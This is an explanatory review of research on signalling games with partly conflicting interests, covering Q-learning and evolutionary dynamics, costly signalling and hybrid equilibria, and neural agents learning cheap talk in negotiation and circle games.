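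Even with random exploration, a receiver who replies instantly need not make the sender cycle. If the reply to A is just under 0.1, the sender in state 0 is almost indifferent between A and C. It can hold the reply there by sending A about 0.8% of the time, which is roughly 25 times as often as random exploration produces A in any one state. Sending A more often would lower both the reply and the sender's payoff from A, while sending it less often would raise both. The sender does not prefer A in any other state, so the code is stable.

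The proof of Theorem 4 appears not to cover this case, because it considers only messages that are sent purely by accident or as often as their synonyms. This would be a wider exception than the one for codes in which state 0 stands alone. However, the balance requires payoff estimates accurate to about 0.0005, and a sender that abandons a message abruptly would overshoot it. Calvano and colleagues' simulations all cycled, so their learners evidently did not reach such a balance.

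### The missing simulation

The most useful test would run Condorelli and Furlan's two learners on six states, with the sender exploring as it does in Calvano and colleagues' model, with a temperature floor of 0.0001 and a random message once in 1,000 rounds. If the code began to cycle, continued exploration would be the cause. If it remained a partition, the instantly replying receiver would be the better explanation. A second test would pair the instantly replying receiver with a sender that explores only through a softmax rule whose temperature falls towards zero. The argument about mistakes that lower payoffs only slightly predicts a partition in that test.

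The result of the first test is hard to predict. A learning receiver changes its reply gradually, so the sender in state 0 might start using an abandoned message before the sender in the middle states prefers it. But with six states and random exploration, the receiver hears a given unused message once in 6,000 rounds, whereas the sender tries it in a given state only once in 36,000. The receiver could therefore change its reply a lot before the sender in state 0 noticed.

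Such a test would also have to drop the original stopping rule. Condorelli and Furlan stop a run after 10,000 rounds of almost no change, which could easily end the run too early if it has a cycle that depends on an event every 36,000 rounds.

### Slower cooling

Condorelli and Furlan tried 25 combinations of learning rate and temperature decay. The learning rates ranged from 0.025 to 0.4. The decay rates ranged from 0.00002 per round, which halves the temperature every 35,000 rounds, down to 0.00000125, which halves it every 555,000. Convergence took about 200,000 rounds at the fastest decay and 3.2 million at the slowest.

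When exploration decayed more slowly, the agents reached equilibrium more often, and their messages were closer to being as informative as those in the best equilibrium. Intermediate learning rates worked best, probably because a low rate leaves the agents' estimates out of date when exploration ends, while a high rate lets a few unlucky rounds overturn them.

Calvano and colleagues' main simulations cool at 0.0001 per round, five times the fastest rate in the other study. Calvano and colleagues also ran slower schedules, whose rates appear only on the axis of a figure. With aligned interests and slow cooling to a very low temperature, the sender nearly always escapes the slightly coarse codes and reaches full revelation, which it never did at the main rate. With a biased sender, slower cooling eventually lowers the sender's average payoff from the final cycling policy. The size of this loss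 is unclear because the figure rescales the payoffs at each bias to run from 0 to 1.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because slow cooling may bring learners closer to equilibrium. That helps Condorelli and Furlan's pair, whose alternative is a worse equilibrium, and it helps an aligned sender, for whom full revelation is an equilibrium. It hurts Calvano and colleagues' biased sender, who gets a higher payoff from cycling than from any partition. The near-indifference of state 0 described above suggests how this could happen, since slow cooling lets the reply to a spare message rise gradually instead of jumping to 0.5. But the final policies still cycled, so this can be at most part of the explanation.

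Calvano and colleagues conclude that a designer who doesn't know whether the sender is biased may prefer faster cooling, even with unlimited time for training. Slower cooling perfects an honest sender but makes a biased one less useful to its owner.

### When one side adapts faster

Brusse and Bruner (2017), in *Responsiveness and Robustness in the David Lewis Signaling Game*, studied unequal speeds in the two-state Lewis game with common interests. They added a slow-down factor $Z$ to the replicator equation:

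$$x_i(t+1) = (1-Z)\,x_i(t)\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f} + Z\,x_i(t).$$

At $Z = 0$ this is the ordinary equation in discrete time, and at $Z = 1$ the population never changes. When one population was slowed to a half or a tenth of the other's speed, random starting populations reached a signalling system more often if senders were faster and less often if receivers were faster.

The relative learning speed of senders and receivers affects whether signalling develops when one state is more common than the other. Suppose the state is "left" 80% of the time, and senders initially use the second signal in 60% of "right" states and 40% of "left" ones. "Left" is still the more likely state after the second signal, because the signal occurs with "left" with probability 0.32 and with "right" with probability 0.12. If receivers learn faster, they learn to act as if the state were always "left", and senders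 then gain nothing from signalling. If senders learn faster, they have time to adopt whichever code suits the few receivers who already respond to signals. The second signal then comes to mean "right", and the slower receivers learn to use it.

Brusse and Bruner also gave receivers a safe third act with a fixed payoff, much as a hedgehog can roll into a ball whatever the threat. When the safe act had a higher payoff than guessing, signalling became rarer, though faster learning by senders partly offset this.

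None of these models includes a conflict of interest, but Brusse and Bruner suggest an application to one. Biologists have observed that animal senders change their signals easily while receivers are slow to change their responses, which is puzzling if senders exploit receivers. Brusse and Bruner propose that the same animals also meet in situations where their interests agree, and that a slow receiver helps both sides in those situations.

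Calvano and colleagues conjecture that when the sender is biased, a slow receiver would instead get less information, because the sender would overcorrect for the receiver's outdated replies.

The three-message example at $b = 0.1$ supports the first part of this conjecture but not the mechanism. In the original cycle, message A falls out of use and the receiver's reply to it jumps from near 0 to 0.5. If the receiver instead moves every reply only a tenth of the way towards its correct value at each update, the reply to A passes through 0.05 on its way up. In state 0 the sender wants a reply of 0.1 and gets about 0.15 from C, so once the reply to A is just above 0.05, the sender starts to use A in the lowest states, which pulls the reply back down. A ends up covering at most about 2% of the states, and the rest of the code settles near the two-interval partition.

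The slow receiver stops the cycle but makes both players worse off. The receiver's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.022 while the code was cycling. However, the simplified sender is given all the receiver's current replies, so a Q-learning sender that must discover them could still overcorrect.

### A sender that anticipates learning

The learners described so far treat the other side's current behaviour as fixed. In opponent-aware gradient methods, a learner instead predicts its payoff after the other side's next learning step. The best known of these methods is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness).

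A stripped-down model shows the effect. Let the sender report the state plus an exaggeration $s$, and let the receiver subtract a discount $r$, so that the action is too high by the gap $s - r$. The sender wants a gap of $b$ and the receiver wants none. If each follows its own gradient, with step sizes $\alpha$ for the sender and $\beta$ for the receiver, the gap settles at

$$s - r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,b,$$

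while $s$ and $r$ both keep rising. The faster learner gets closer to what it wants.

Now let the sender foresee that the receiver's next step will remove a share $q$ of the gap. Exaggerating more then seems less worthwhile, because part of any increase will be undone. With equal step sizes the gap becomes

$$s - r = \frac{1-q}{1+(1-q)^2}\,b.$$

The gap falls from $0.5b$ without foresight to $0.4b$ at $q = 0.5$ and about $0.1b$ at $q = 0.9$. This helps the receiver and hurts the sender, because looking one step ahead discourages the exaggeration that kept the sender ahead of the receiver. A sender who planned over many rounds would raise $s$ just fast enough to hold the gap at $b$ forever, which would require an endless supply of higher messages. With a finite set, the sender reaches the highest message, the receiver can no longer tell the highest states apart, and the model no longer applies.

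### A receiver that trains the sender

A patient receiver could refuse to adapt. Suppose that $b = 0.1$ and the receiver permanently fixes its replies so that the sender can obtain any action up to 0.9 by sending the right message. The sender then faces a fixed decision problem, as in Garrido-Merchán's case of an opponent who has stopped learning. It learns to obtain its ideal action in every state up to 0.8 and the action 0.9 in every higher state.

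The receiver's average loss is then about 0.009 and the sender's about 0.003, compared with 0.031 and 0.041 in the best partition equilibrium. The receiver knows that nearly every action is 0.1 too high, but if it began to correct for this, the sender would start exaggerating again.

Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a patient, rational receiver could eventually impose its preferred messaging policy by penalising unwanted messages, at least if the sender gives weight to future payoffs. They leave this case for future work. They model receivers as short-sighted because a rental platform uses one algorithm for many hosts, so a single host has little chance of influencing what the algorithm learns.

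### Persuading a receiver who learns

The receiver can also be the only player who learns. In each round of the model in Lin and Chen's *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024), the receiver chooses its replies based on past experience, and then the sender picks a messaging rule without having committed to one. Lin and Chen compare the sender's average payoff with the commitment payoff, which is the most the sender could earn by publicly binding itself to a rule and facing a receiver who replies optimally.

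Their first result concerns no-regret receivers, whose average payoff approaches what they would have earned from the best fixed assignment of actions to messages. A sender facing such a receiver can come arbitrarily close to the commitment payoff by using one fixed rule throughout, without knowing which algorithm the receiver uses.

In the Crawford–Sobel game, that rule is essentially to tell the truth. At $b = 0.1$, the average loss of a sender who tells the truth in every round would approach 0.01, about a quarter of its loss in the best partition equilibrium. The guarantee can be slow to take effect, because with standard learning algorithms the worst-case shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds. Cutting it to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

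Whether a sender can do better still by changing its rule depends on how the receiver learns. Suppose the receiver answers each message with the average of all the states in which it has heard that message. The sender is honest for the first 1,000 uses of each message, then starts sending each message when the state is 0.1 lower than the message used to mean. The receiver's average still includes the honest uses, so it adjusts slowly, and over the next 1,000 uses the sender's average loss is only about 0.001 in the states where it can exaggerate. Lin and Chen prove that in some games a sender can earn substantially more than the commitment payoff against a learner that relies on past averages. A year earlier, *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) reached a similar conclusion, finding that small mistakes by the receiver barely change what a sender can earn, whereas learning can change it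 a great deal.

A receiver that meets a stronger condition, no swap regret, prevents this. Such a receiver also could not have gained by systematically replacing one of its actions with another, for example by playing 0.5 whenever it had played 0.6 after a given message. Lin and Chen show that, in the long run, no sender can earn more than the commitment payoff against this receiver, even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm and changes its own rule every round.

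A designer can also build the receiver's incentives into the sender's training. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) treat each message as a recommended action and impose obedience constraints, which require that the receiver not expect to gain by choosing a different action. In the Crawford–Sobel game, each recommended action would have to equal the average of the states in which the sender recommends it, which rules out systematic exaggeration. They report that the constraints significantly improve performance in their experiments. The method needs the receiver's payoffs as an input, whereas plain Q-learning for the sender does not.

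### When a slow policy works like a commitment

A slowly changing policy gives the receiver much of what a public promise would, because there is time to learn the code before it changes. How much time this takes differs greatly between messages. A receiver with a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 22 observations to close 90% of the distance to a new value. If the sender uses six messages equally often, that takes about 130 rounds. For a message that arrives only through random exploration at the rate above, it takes about 130,000. The same policy can therefore be practically a commitment for the messages in use and a moving target for the spare ones. (A Q-learning receiver would need longer in both cases, since it also has to try out different actions.)

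The sender must also account for the receiver's reaction, which slow learning alone does not ensure. When Calvano and colleagues' sender tries an exaggeration, it observes the payoff while the receiver still trusts the message. A sender with a real commitment would compare the payoffs after the receiver had adjusted.

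## What does evolution do when senders and receivers partly disagree?

The more senders' and receivers' preferences agree, the more often evolution leads them to communicate. Communication is possible even when their preferences are directly opposed, because a code that never stops changing can carry some information, but this seems to require almost no mutation. If signaling reduces a sender's payoff, but not by enough to keep every sender honest, populations often end up near a code in which signals are honest only part of the time.

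Most of these results come from the replicator dynamics, with one population of senders and another of receivers.

### A two-state example

*Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) describes a small game in which partial conflict can destroy a working code. The state is "high" 40% of the time and "low" otherwise, and sending a message doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. The receiver wants to match the state, while the sender always prefers the high act. These are the simplest payoffs that produce the averages reported in the paper, with the sender's payoff first:

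| | High act | Low act |
|---|---|---|
| High state | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low state | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

The conflict is mild because the two sides agree in the high state, and in the low state the sender gains only 0.2 from the wrong act.

Suppose that each population contains just two strategies. Honest senders report the state, and exaggerators always say "high". Trusting receivers do what the message suggests, and sceptics always choose the low act, which is the best choice without information. With a trusting receiver, an honest sender earns 0.88 on average and an exaggerator earns 1. With a sceptic, both earn 0.48. A trusting receiver earns 1 from honest senders and 0.4 from exaggerators, while a sceptic always earns 0.6. If $x$ is the share of honest senders and $y$ the share of trusting receivers, the replicator equations become

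$$\dot x = -0.12\,y\,x(1-x), \qquad \dot y = (0.6x - 0.2)\,y(1-y).$$

Suppose 90% of senders are honest and 50% of receivers are trusting at the start. Honest senders earn 0.68 and exaggerators earn 0.74, so the share of honest senders falls at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.06, or about 0.005 per unit of time. Trusting receivers earn 0.94 and sceptics earn 0.6, so the share of trusting receivers rises at a rate of 0.085, about 16 times as fast. The equations then give the following path.

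| Time | Honest senders | Trusting receivers | Receivers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 77% | 96% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 51% | 99% | 0.71 |
| 40 | 9% | 98% | 0.46 |
| 60 | 1% | 65% | 0.47 |
| 80 | 0.6% | 3% | 0.59 |

Trust keeps growing until honest senders fall to a third of the sender population, around time 26. From then on, receivers would do better to ignore the messages, but nearly all of them still trust the sender, and sceptics take a long time to spread. The share of honest senders stops falling at 0.6% because exaggeration has no advantage once receivers ignore the messages.

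Adding the other possible strategies wouldn't create a better equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues note that in every equilibrium of this game, the messages are independent of the state and the receiver chooses the low act.

### Random games with more or less common interest

One example can't show how often conflict has this effect, so Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) sampled games at random in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*. Their games have three equally likely states, three acts and three messages that don't themselves affect payoffs. Every payoff is a random whole number from 0 to 99.

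They measure common interest by comparing how the two sides rank the acts. In each state there are three pairs of acts, so a game has nine comparisons in all. Their measure $C$ is the share of comparisons on which sender and receiver agree. It is 1 if the rankings are the same in every state, 0 if they are always reversed, and can take ten values in total. (With unequally likely states, each state counts in proportion to its probability, so $C$ is 0.4 in the two-state example above.)

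Martínez and Godfrey-Smith generated 1,500 games at each value of $C$ and started each game from 1,000 random pairs of populations, for a total of 15 million runs across all values of $C$. Each population had 27 pure strategies, and each run lasted 1,000 units of time. They then measured the mutual information between states and acts, which is positive only if senders reveal something and receivers respond to it. They counted a run as communicating if the mutual information exceeded 0.001 bits, out of a possible 1.58.

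The share of communicating runs rises smoothly with $C$, from almost none at 0 to a large majority at 1. A run counts as communicating if it meets a very low threshold, so the share doesn't measure how much information a typical run carries at each level. Even with full agreement ($C = 1$), there were 165 games in which no run led to communication, because the same act was best in every state and the receiver had nothing to learn.

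An earlier study of the same kind of game, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's *Communication and Common Interest*, counted how many games at each value of $C$ have an equilibrium with communication. The two series have a correlation of 0.999, but populations don't always reach the equilibria. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith know of 24 games at $C = 0$, where preferences are fully reversed, that have an informative equilibrium. In all of them, some starting populations keep communicating, but none approaches the equilibrium.

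$C$ also ignores the size of the payoffs. Two games can have the same $C$ even if the sender gains 0.2 from misleading the receiver in one and 20 in the other. It is therefore rather surprising that $C$ predicts outcomes well across thousands of random games, and it can still predict poorly for a particular game.

### Taking turns to exploit each other

About ten thousand runs with $C = 0$ communicated at the end. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith put the total at half a million, whereas their design implies 1.5 million, so the share is either 2% or 0.7%. None of these runs was settling down. Most had entered a cycle, as in the game with these payoffs:

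| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 31, 7 | 0, 95 | 57, 26 |
| Act 2 | 5, 71 | 99, 1 | 15, 62 |
| Act 3 | 17, 66 | 62, 23 | 28, 48 |

In the run they describe, senders always use message 1 in state 3 and never in state 1. The cycle comes from what senders do in state 2. While message 1 mostly means state 3, more and more receivers answer it with act 2, which earns them 62 in that state. But act 2 earns senders 99 in state 2, so they begin to use message 1 in state 2 too. Message 1 now often means state 2, where act 1 earns receivers 95, so receivers switch to act 1. This gives senders 0 in state 2, so they go back to message 2, which earns them 62. Message 1 then mostly means state 3 again. Receivers lag senders by about three units of time, and the information stays between 0.67 and 0.69 bits throughout.

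Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's explanation has two parts, one of which is this alternating exploitation. To use information against the sender, a receiver must let the message guide its action, which also lets the sender influence that action.

The other part is a limited kind of cooperation. Because message 1 never occurs in state 1, the receiver can always rely on it to rule out that state. The message stands for a "bundle" of states 2 and 3, and the receiver's mixture of acts 1 and 2 is similarly a bundle of acts. Averaging the payoffs over the sender's bundles at one moment in the cycle raises $C$ from 0 to 0.66, and averaging over both players' bundles raises it to 1. This describes the temporary common ground well, but I doubt that it explains why the cycle persists, since current behaviour produces the bundles. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith also point out this limitation.

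Other runs looked chaotic. In one, senders were perfectly informative roughly half the time, even though the receivers were using the information against them. This result depends on strategies that become extremely rare and later become common again. When the researchers treated any strategy with a share below $10^{-10}$ as extinct, perfect signalling no longer appeared. Few real populations could behave like this, because a share of $10^{-10}$ is one individual in ten billion.

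### Chaos in a zero-sum game

In *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012), Elliott Wagner had found chaos in a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses. This is a stronger condition than reversed rankings. Wagner's payoffs resemble rock–paper–scissors. In the simplest version, each state has one act that gives the receiver 1 and the sender −1, one that does the opposite, and one that gives both 0. The acts rotate through these roles from state to state.

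In equilibrium, the messages carry no information about the state. But under the replicator dynamics, play doesn't converge to equilibrium, and messages change the probabilities of the states. Wagner measures this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average information gained, in bits, from replacing the old probabilities with the new ones. If three states are equally likely, a message that raises the probability of one to 1/2 and lowers the other two to 1/4 carries 0.085 bits.

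To see why play can't converge, consider the quantity

$$H = \frac{1}{27}\sum_i \ln x_i + \frac{1}{27}\sum_j \ln y_j,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the shares of the 27 sender strategies and 27 receiver strategies. Under the replicator equation, $\ln x_i$ changes at the rate $f_i - \bar f$, the strategy's payoff minus its population's average. The 27 values of $f_i$ average 0, because choosing a sender strategy completely at random gives the receiver no information, and then every act pays 0 on average. So the senders' half of $H$ changes at the rate $-\bar f$ for senders. The same argument gives $-\bar f$ for receivers. In a zero-sum game these two averages are equal and opposite, so $H$ never changes.

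$H$ is highest when all strategies are equally common, which is complete babbling. A population that starts elsewhere has a lower $H$, and because $H$ is conserved, it can't get there. No strategy can die out either, since the logarithm of its frequency would fall without limit, and $H$ would fall with it. The population also can't reach any other babbling mixture that contains every strategy, because each has its own conserved quantity and the same argument applies.

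Physicists call such motion conservative. A frictionless pendulum is the standard example, as it keeps its energy and never comes to rest. "Chaotic" adds that two populations that start almost identically soon move so far apart that the course of one is no guide to the course of the other, although the equations contain no randomness. (Huttegger and colleagues describe Wagner's result as a strange attractor. Conservative motion has no attractor here, because populations that start with different values of $H$ keep them.)

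The information benefits neither side in the long run. No strategy's share shrinks to nothing, so over a long enough period each strategy's average payoff must equal its population's average. With these payoffs, each side therefore earns 0 on average, as under babbling, and each message accompanies all three states equally often. A receiver could learn from the messages only by knowing what they mean at the moment.

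$H$ also shows that the motion is fragile. Suppose that individuals in both populations occasionally mutate, with every strategy equally likely to result. Mutation makes rare strategies more common and common ones rarer, so $H$ rises until all strategies are equally common. Any mutation rate above zero therefore eventually leads to babbling, although this may take a very long time if the rate is low.

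Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found a similar result in simulations. When each individual had a 0.5% chance of switching to a random strategy, communication still increased smoothly with $C$, but no communication occurred in any run with $C = 0$. They suggest that a more structured pattern of mutation might produce a different result.

Here both populations adjust gradually, and random changes dampen the motion. Roughly the opposite happens with Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sender, whose random experiments keep the code changing.

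### Signals that cost too little for full honesty

So far, messages have been free to send. Biologists and economists have long argued that a cost can keep signals honest despite a conflict of interest, provided it deters those who would lie. This leaves open what evolution does when the cost is too low to deter them.

Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* studies this question with a simplified version of Michael Spence's model of education. Workers know their own ability, which is worth either 1 or 2 to an employer. Education doesn't change ability, but it costs a low-ability worker $e$ and a high-ability worker $e/2$. Employers either pay everyone the average value of workers' ability or pay 2 to educated workers and 1 to the rest.

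A low-ability worker who buys education gains 1 in wages from an employer who listens. If $e$ is between 1 and 2, education is worth buying only for high-ability workers, so full honesty is an equilibrium. If $e$ is below 1, full honesty is no longer an equilibrium, and a mixed one, known as a hybrid equilibrium, takes its place. In it, all high-ability workers and some low-ability workers buy education, and only some employers listen.

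Take $e = 0.5$ and suppose that both ability levels are equally common. In the hybrid equilibrium half the low-ability workers buy education, so two thirds of educated workers have high ability. Half the employers listen. Let $x$ be the share of low-ability workers who buy education and $y$ the share of employers who listen. When all high-ability workers are educated, the replicator equations are

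$$\dot x = \tfrac12 x(1-x)\left(y-\tfrac12\right), \qquad \dot y = \tfrac12 y(1-y)\left(\tfrac12-x\right).$$

If more than half the employers listen to the signal, more low-ability workers buy education. Once more than half of the low-ability workers buy it, the signal is too unreliable and employers stop listening. Education is then no longer worthwhile for low-ability workers, so they stop buying it, and employers begin to listen again. The populations circle the hybrid equilibrium in closed loops, for much the same reason as in the zero-sum game. Some populations that start with uneducated high-ability workers spiral towards these loops. Under best-response dynamics, the populations converge to the hybrid equilibrium instead.

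Because the loops neither shrink nor grow, even a slight change to the equations could make the populations spiral away from the equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues report a proof that small rates of mutation make the populations spiral inwards and settle. Mutation therefore ends the cycling, as it does in the zero-sum game, but it leaves a partly honest code instead of babbling.

### Why partial honesty may matter more than full honesty

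Wagner also studied a game with two levels of education, in which both equilibria were possible. The more expensive level cost 1.025, barely enough for full honesty, while the cheaper one cost between 0.2 and 0.9. At every cost Wagner tried, more of the random starting populations ended at or around the hybrid equilibrium than at full honesty. Many ended with no communication, which is stable whatever education costs.

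The reason seems to be that some codes need more employers to trust them before they can get started. A high-ability worker gains from education only if the share of employers who respond to it is above $e/2$. This threshold is just over half at a cost of $e = 1.025$, but only a quarter at $e = 0.5$.

The same pattern appears outside job markets. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) simulated the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which an offspring can send a costly signal of need to a parent who decides whether to feed it. Where both fully honest and hybrid equilibria were possible, evolution was unlikely to lead to full honesty.

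According to Huttegger and colleagues, the signal costs that researchers observe in field studies and experiments are generally too low to sustain full honesty. This is another reason to take partly honest, hybrid equilibria seriously, but low costs also fit other explanations. For example, Wagner mentions the argument that honest signals can be free as long as dishonest ones are costly.

Hannah Rubin, Justin Bruner, Cailin O'Connor and Simon Huttegger tested the prediction in a laboratory. Their subjects played a signalling game in which the signalling cost was too low to align the interests of sender and receiver, so the theory predicts a partly informative code. *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (2015), an early version of the study, reports that subjects did learn to communicate. The published version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), concludes that partial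 communication can occur even when interests do not coincide.

This supports the prediction, but we'd also expect some communication if people are more honest than their payoffs justify, as they often are in Crawford–Sobel experiments. Varying the cost would help separate the two explanations. In Wagner's hybrid equilibrium, a higher cost makes more employers act on the signal but doesn't change how many low-ability workers buy education. If senders instead became more honest as the cost rose, and receivers trusted them no more than before, the hybrid equilibrium would describe their behaviour poorly.

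### Why Noble found communication only with mutual gain

Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about communication under conflict. In his model of food and alarm calls, a signaller sees whether the state is high or low and may send a signal, which lowers its payoff by 1. The receiver may respond, which lowers the receiver's payoff by 1. A response in the high state also adds $P_S$ to the signaller's payoff and $P_R$ to the receiver's, and either number may be negative. In the low state, the receiver's response doesn't affect the signaller's payoff.

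Noble evolved populations of 100 for 500 generations, with 25 runs for each of the 121 pairs of whole-number payoffs from −5 to 5. Communication was stable only when both sides gained more than their costs. When populations started out silent, communication evolved in an even smaller range of cases. This was because receivers who gained a lot from responding in the high state responded all the time, so signallers had no reason to signal.

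Noble's definition of conflict explains much of the difference. He counts interests as conflicting only when one side loses from the exchange as a whole. By that standard, the Crawford–Sobel game with a bias of 0.1 has no conflict, since both sides do better with the two-interval code than with babbling. Noble himself points out that if conflict means each side would like the other to follow a different strategy, then all the signalling in his model evolved despite a conflict.

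The rest of the difference probably comes from what an exploited sender can do. In Noble's game, a signaller who loses from the response can fall silent without penalty and then has no reason to signal again. In the cycling games of Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, the sender cares about the receiver's act in every state, so it can gain by changing which message it sends in which state. Noble's populations also mutate more. Each of the four genes in his basic model has a 1% mutation rate, so about 4% of offspring are changed. This is several times the rate that eliminated communication at $C = 0$.

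Noble did find some exceptions. When the signaller could gain 5 and the receiver could only lose its response cost, communication appeared in bursts but didn't last. Communication also evolved against the receivers' interests in the signalling game when receivers had another reason to respond readily, such as using the same senses to find food, and when their strategies mutated ten times more slowly than the signallers'.

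### What small populations change

One of Noble's variants resembles the two-state example at the start of this section. In that variant, the signaller wants a response in both states, and communication almost completely breaks down. But Huttegger and colleagues report that small populations in the two-state example spend most of their time communicating perfectly.

In one model, an individual dies at each step and a newcomer copies someone else, favouring those who earn more. Everyone plays both sender and receiver. Mutations are extremely rare, so the whole population nearly always uses the same strategy. It spends 57% of its time in perfect signalling, which isn't an equilibrium, and only 19% in the game's equilibria.

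The payoffs show why. In a population that always says "low" and always chooses the low act, individuals average 0.54 over the two roles. A lone signaller, who reports the state honestly and trusts messages, also earns 0.54 and so has no disadvantage. If a few more signallers arise by chance, they earn 0.94 with one another and spread quickly. An exaggerator who invades a population of signallers earns 1, compared with their 0.94. This advantage is much smaller, and in a small population chance often wipes out such a strategy before it can spread.

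Signallers have a much stronger incentive to exaggerate in Noble's variant than in the two-state example. With a benefit of 5 and a signal cost of 1, a signaller facing trusting receivers averages 2 by being honest and 4 by always signalling. Exaggerating thus adds 2 to the signaller's payoff, as much as honest communication does. In the two-state example, exaggerating adds only 0.12 to the sender's payoff, while communication adds 0.40. Mutations are also more frequent in Noble's variant, so exaggerators appear more often, and signals are costly rather than free.

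Huttegger and colleagues find that small populations keep signalling over a wide range of selection strengths and state probabilities, but the share of time spent signalling falls as the population grows. In a very large population, chance no longer sustains signalling, and the process behaves like a version of the replicator dynamics, under which communication in this game disappears.

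## Do neural-network agents with competing rewards learn to communicate?

Neural-network agents can learn to communicate despite competing rewards, at least when both gain from it. In a well-known early experiment, selfish agents did not learn to communicate, but the rules gave them almost no use for messages. The main positive result comes from a game on a circle. That game has no coarse code of the Crawford–Sobel kind for the agents to settle on, so the result shows that messages can carry information, but not that a stable code forms.

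### Selfish agents who bargain

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has a private value, from 0 to 10, for each type of item. The agents take turns proposing a division, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If neither accepts within a random limit of 4 to 10 turns, both get nothing.

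The agents have two possible communication channels. The proposal channel shows each agent the other's proposals, which are binding if accepted. The second channel is for cheap talk, and carries strings of symbols with no prior meaning. When the proposal channel is closed, proposals are still binding if accepted, but the other agent can't see them.

Cao and colleagues compared selfish agents, which receive only the value of their own items, with "prosocial" agents, which each receive the sum of both agents' values. The scores below are the pair's total as a share of the highest possible total, averaged over 20 training runs.

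| Open channels | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals only | 0.81 to 0.95 (middle half of results) | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Exchanging symbols helped prosocial agents but not selfish ones, which mostly repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the agents' private values from the messages. For selfish agents, its accuracy was 21% for the first agent and 25% for the second, compared with 20% without messages. For prosocial agents, its accuracy was 26% for the first and 81% for the second, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener.

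Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. Their reward formula allows an agent to give any weight to its partner's reward, but they tested these pairs only with weights of 0 and 1.

The rules of the game also explain much of the failure to communicate. When agents can see only the symbols, they must decide whether to accept a proposal they can't see. A selfish proposer therefore loses nothing by demanding every item, whatever its partner has said about how much it values them. Perfectly rational players would do the same, so the failure need not reflect a weakness of neural networks.

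The scores fit this account. An item is worth 5 on average to each agent, and the higher of the two agents' values averages about 6.8. If one agent takes everything, the pair therefore gets about 73% of the maximum, close to the 75% observed. A similar estimate shows why prosocial agents do so well without communicating. If one agent keeps the items it values above average and gives away the rest, the pair gets about 93% of the maximum.

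Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents' lack of memory also mattered, because it prevented them from punishing a lie. But a lack of memory doesn't always prevent communication, since Condorelli and Furlan's tabular learners have no memory either and still communicate.

### A circle with an adjustable gap

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, study the cases between full cooperation and full conflict. In their game, the sender's target is a random point on a circle, and the receiver's target lies a fixed number of degrees further round. The sender sees its target and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point. Each agent's loss is the length of the shorter arc between that point and its own target.

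The gap $b$ between the targets corresponds to the bias in the Crawford–Sobel game. At 0° the agents want the same thing. At 180° the targets are opposite each other, and the two losses add up to 180° wherever the receiver goes, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Interests in the Crawford–Sobel game are never fully opposed, because both sides always prefer a moderate action to one far above both of their ideals.

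Both agents are small neural networks, and each learns only from its own loss. The sender chooses one symbol from a fixed set, so it learns by reinforcement, while the receiver outputs a number and can learn directly from the gradient of its loss.

If the messages carry no information, both agents lose 90° on average, whatever the gap $b$ between their targets. If the receiver always hits its own target, it loses nothing and the sender loses $b$. Compared with no communication, perfect communication therefore benefits both agents when the gap is below 90° and only the receiver when it is above.

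Noukhovitch and colleagues found this pattern in their results. Communication was "proportional to cooperation", so the agents communicated most when the gap between their interests was small and less as it widened. They used standard learning algorithms and gave neither agent a reward for being informative or for helping the other. Selfish neural agents can therefore learn to use cheap talk, contrary to the strong reading of the negotiation result.

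### Why the circle has no partition benchmark

Noukhovitch and colleagues did not work out the equilibria of their game. The usual construction fails on a circle, as a short argument shows.

Suppose the sender divides the circle into arcs and the receiver answers each message with a single point. The receiver's best answer is the middle of the arc. At each boundary the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring answers, which again requires each arc to be $4b$ longer than the one before it. This can work on a line because it has ends, but on a circle the last arc borders the first, so the first arc would have to be longer than itself.

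Babbling is an equilibrium for every gap, but no code of this kind is an equilibrium for any gap above 0°. The argument does not cover codes in which the receiver chooses at random between several points after the same message, and nobody appears to have analyzed those for this game.

The trained agents may therefore be communicating with a code in which the meanings of the messages keep shifting. For example, suppose the gap is 30° and four messages each cover an arc of 90°. The receiver answers with the middle of each arc. The sender then prefers a neighbouring message near one end of every arc, so all four boundaries shift by 30° in the same direction. The receiver shifts its answers by 30° to match, and the sender shifts the boundaries again. After three such updates, each message covers the arc that its neighbour covered at the start.

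The code in this example never stops rotating, but it stays equally informative. After each reply by the receiver, the receiver's loss is always 22.5° and the sender's is always 32.5°. A plot of the two losses would be flat, just as it would be if the agents had agreed on a fixed language. The rotation doesn't require a spare message, unlike the cycles in Calvano and colleagues' model.

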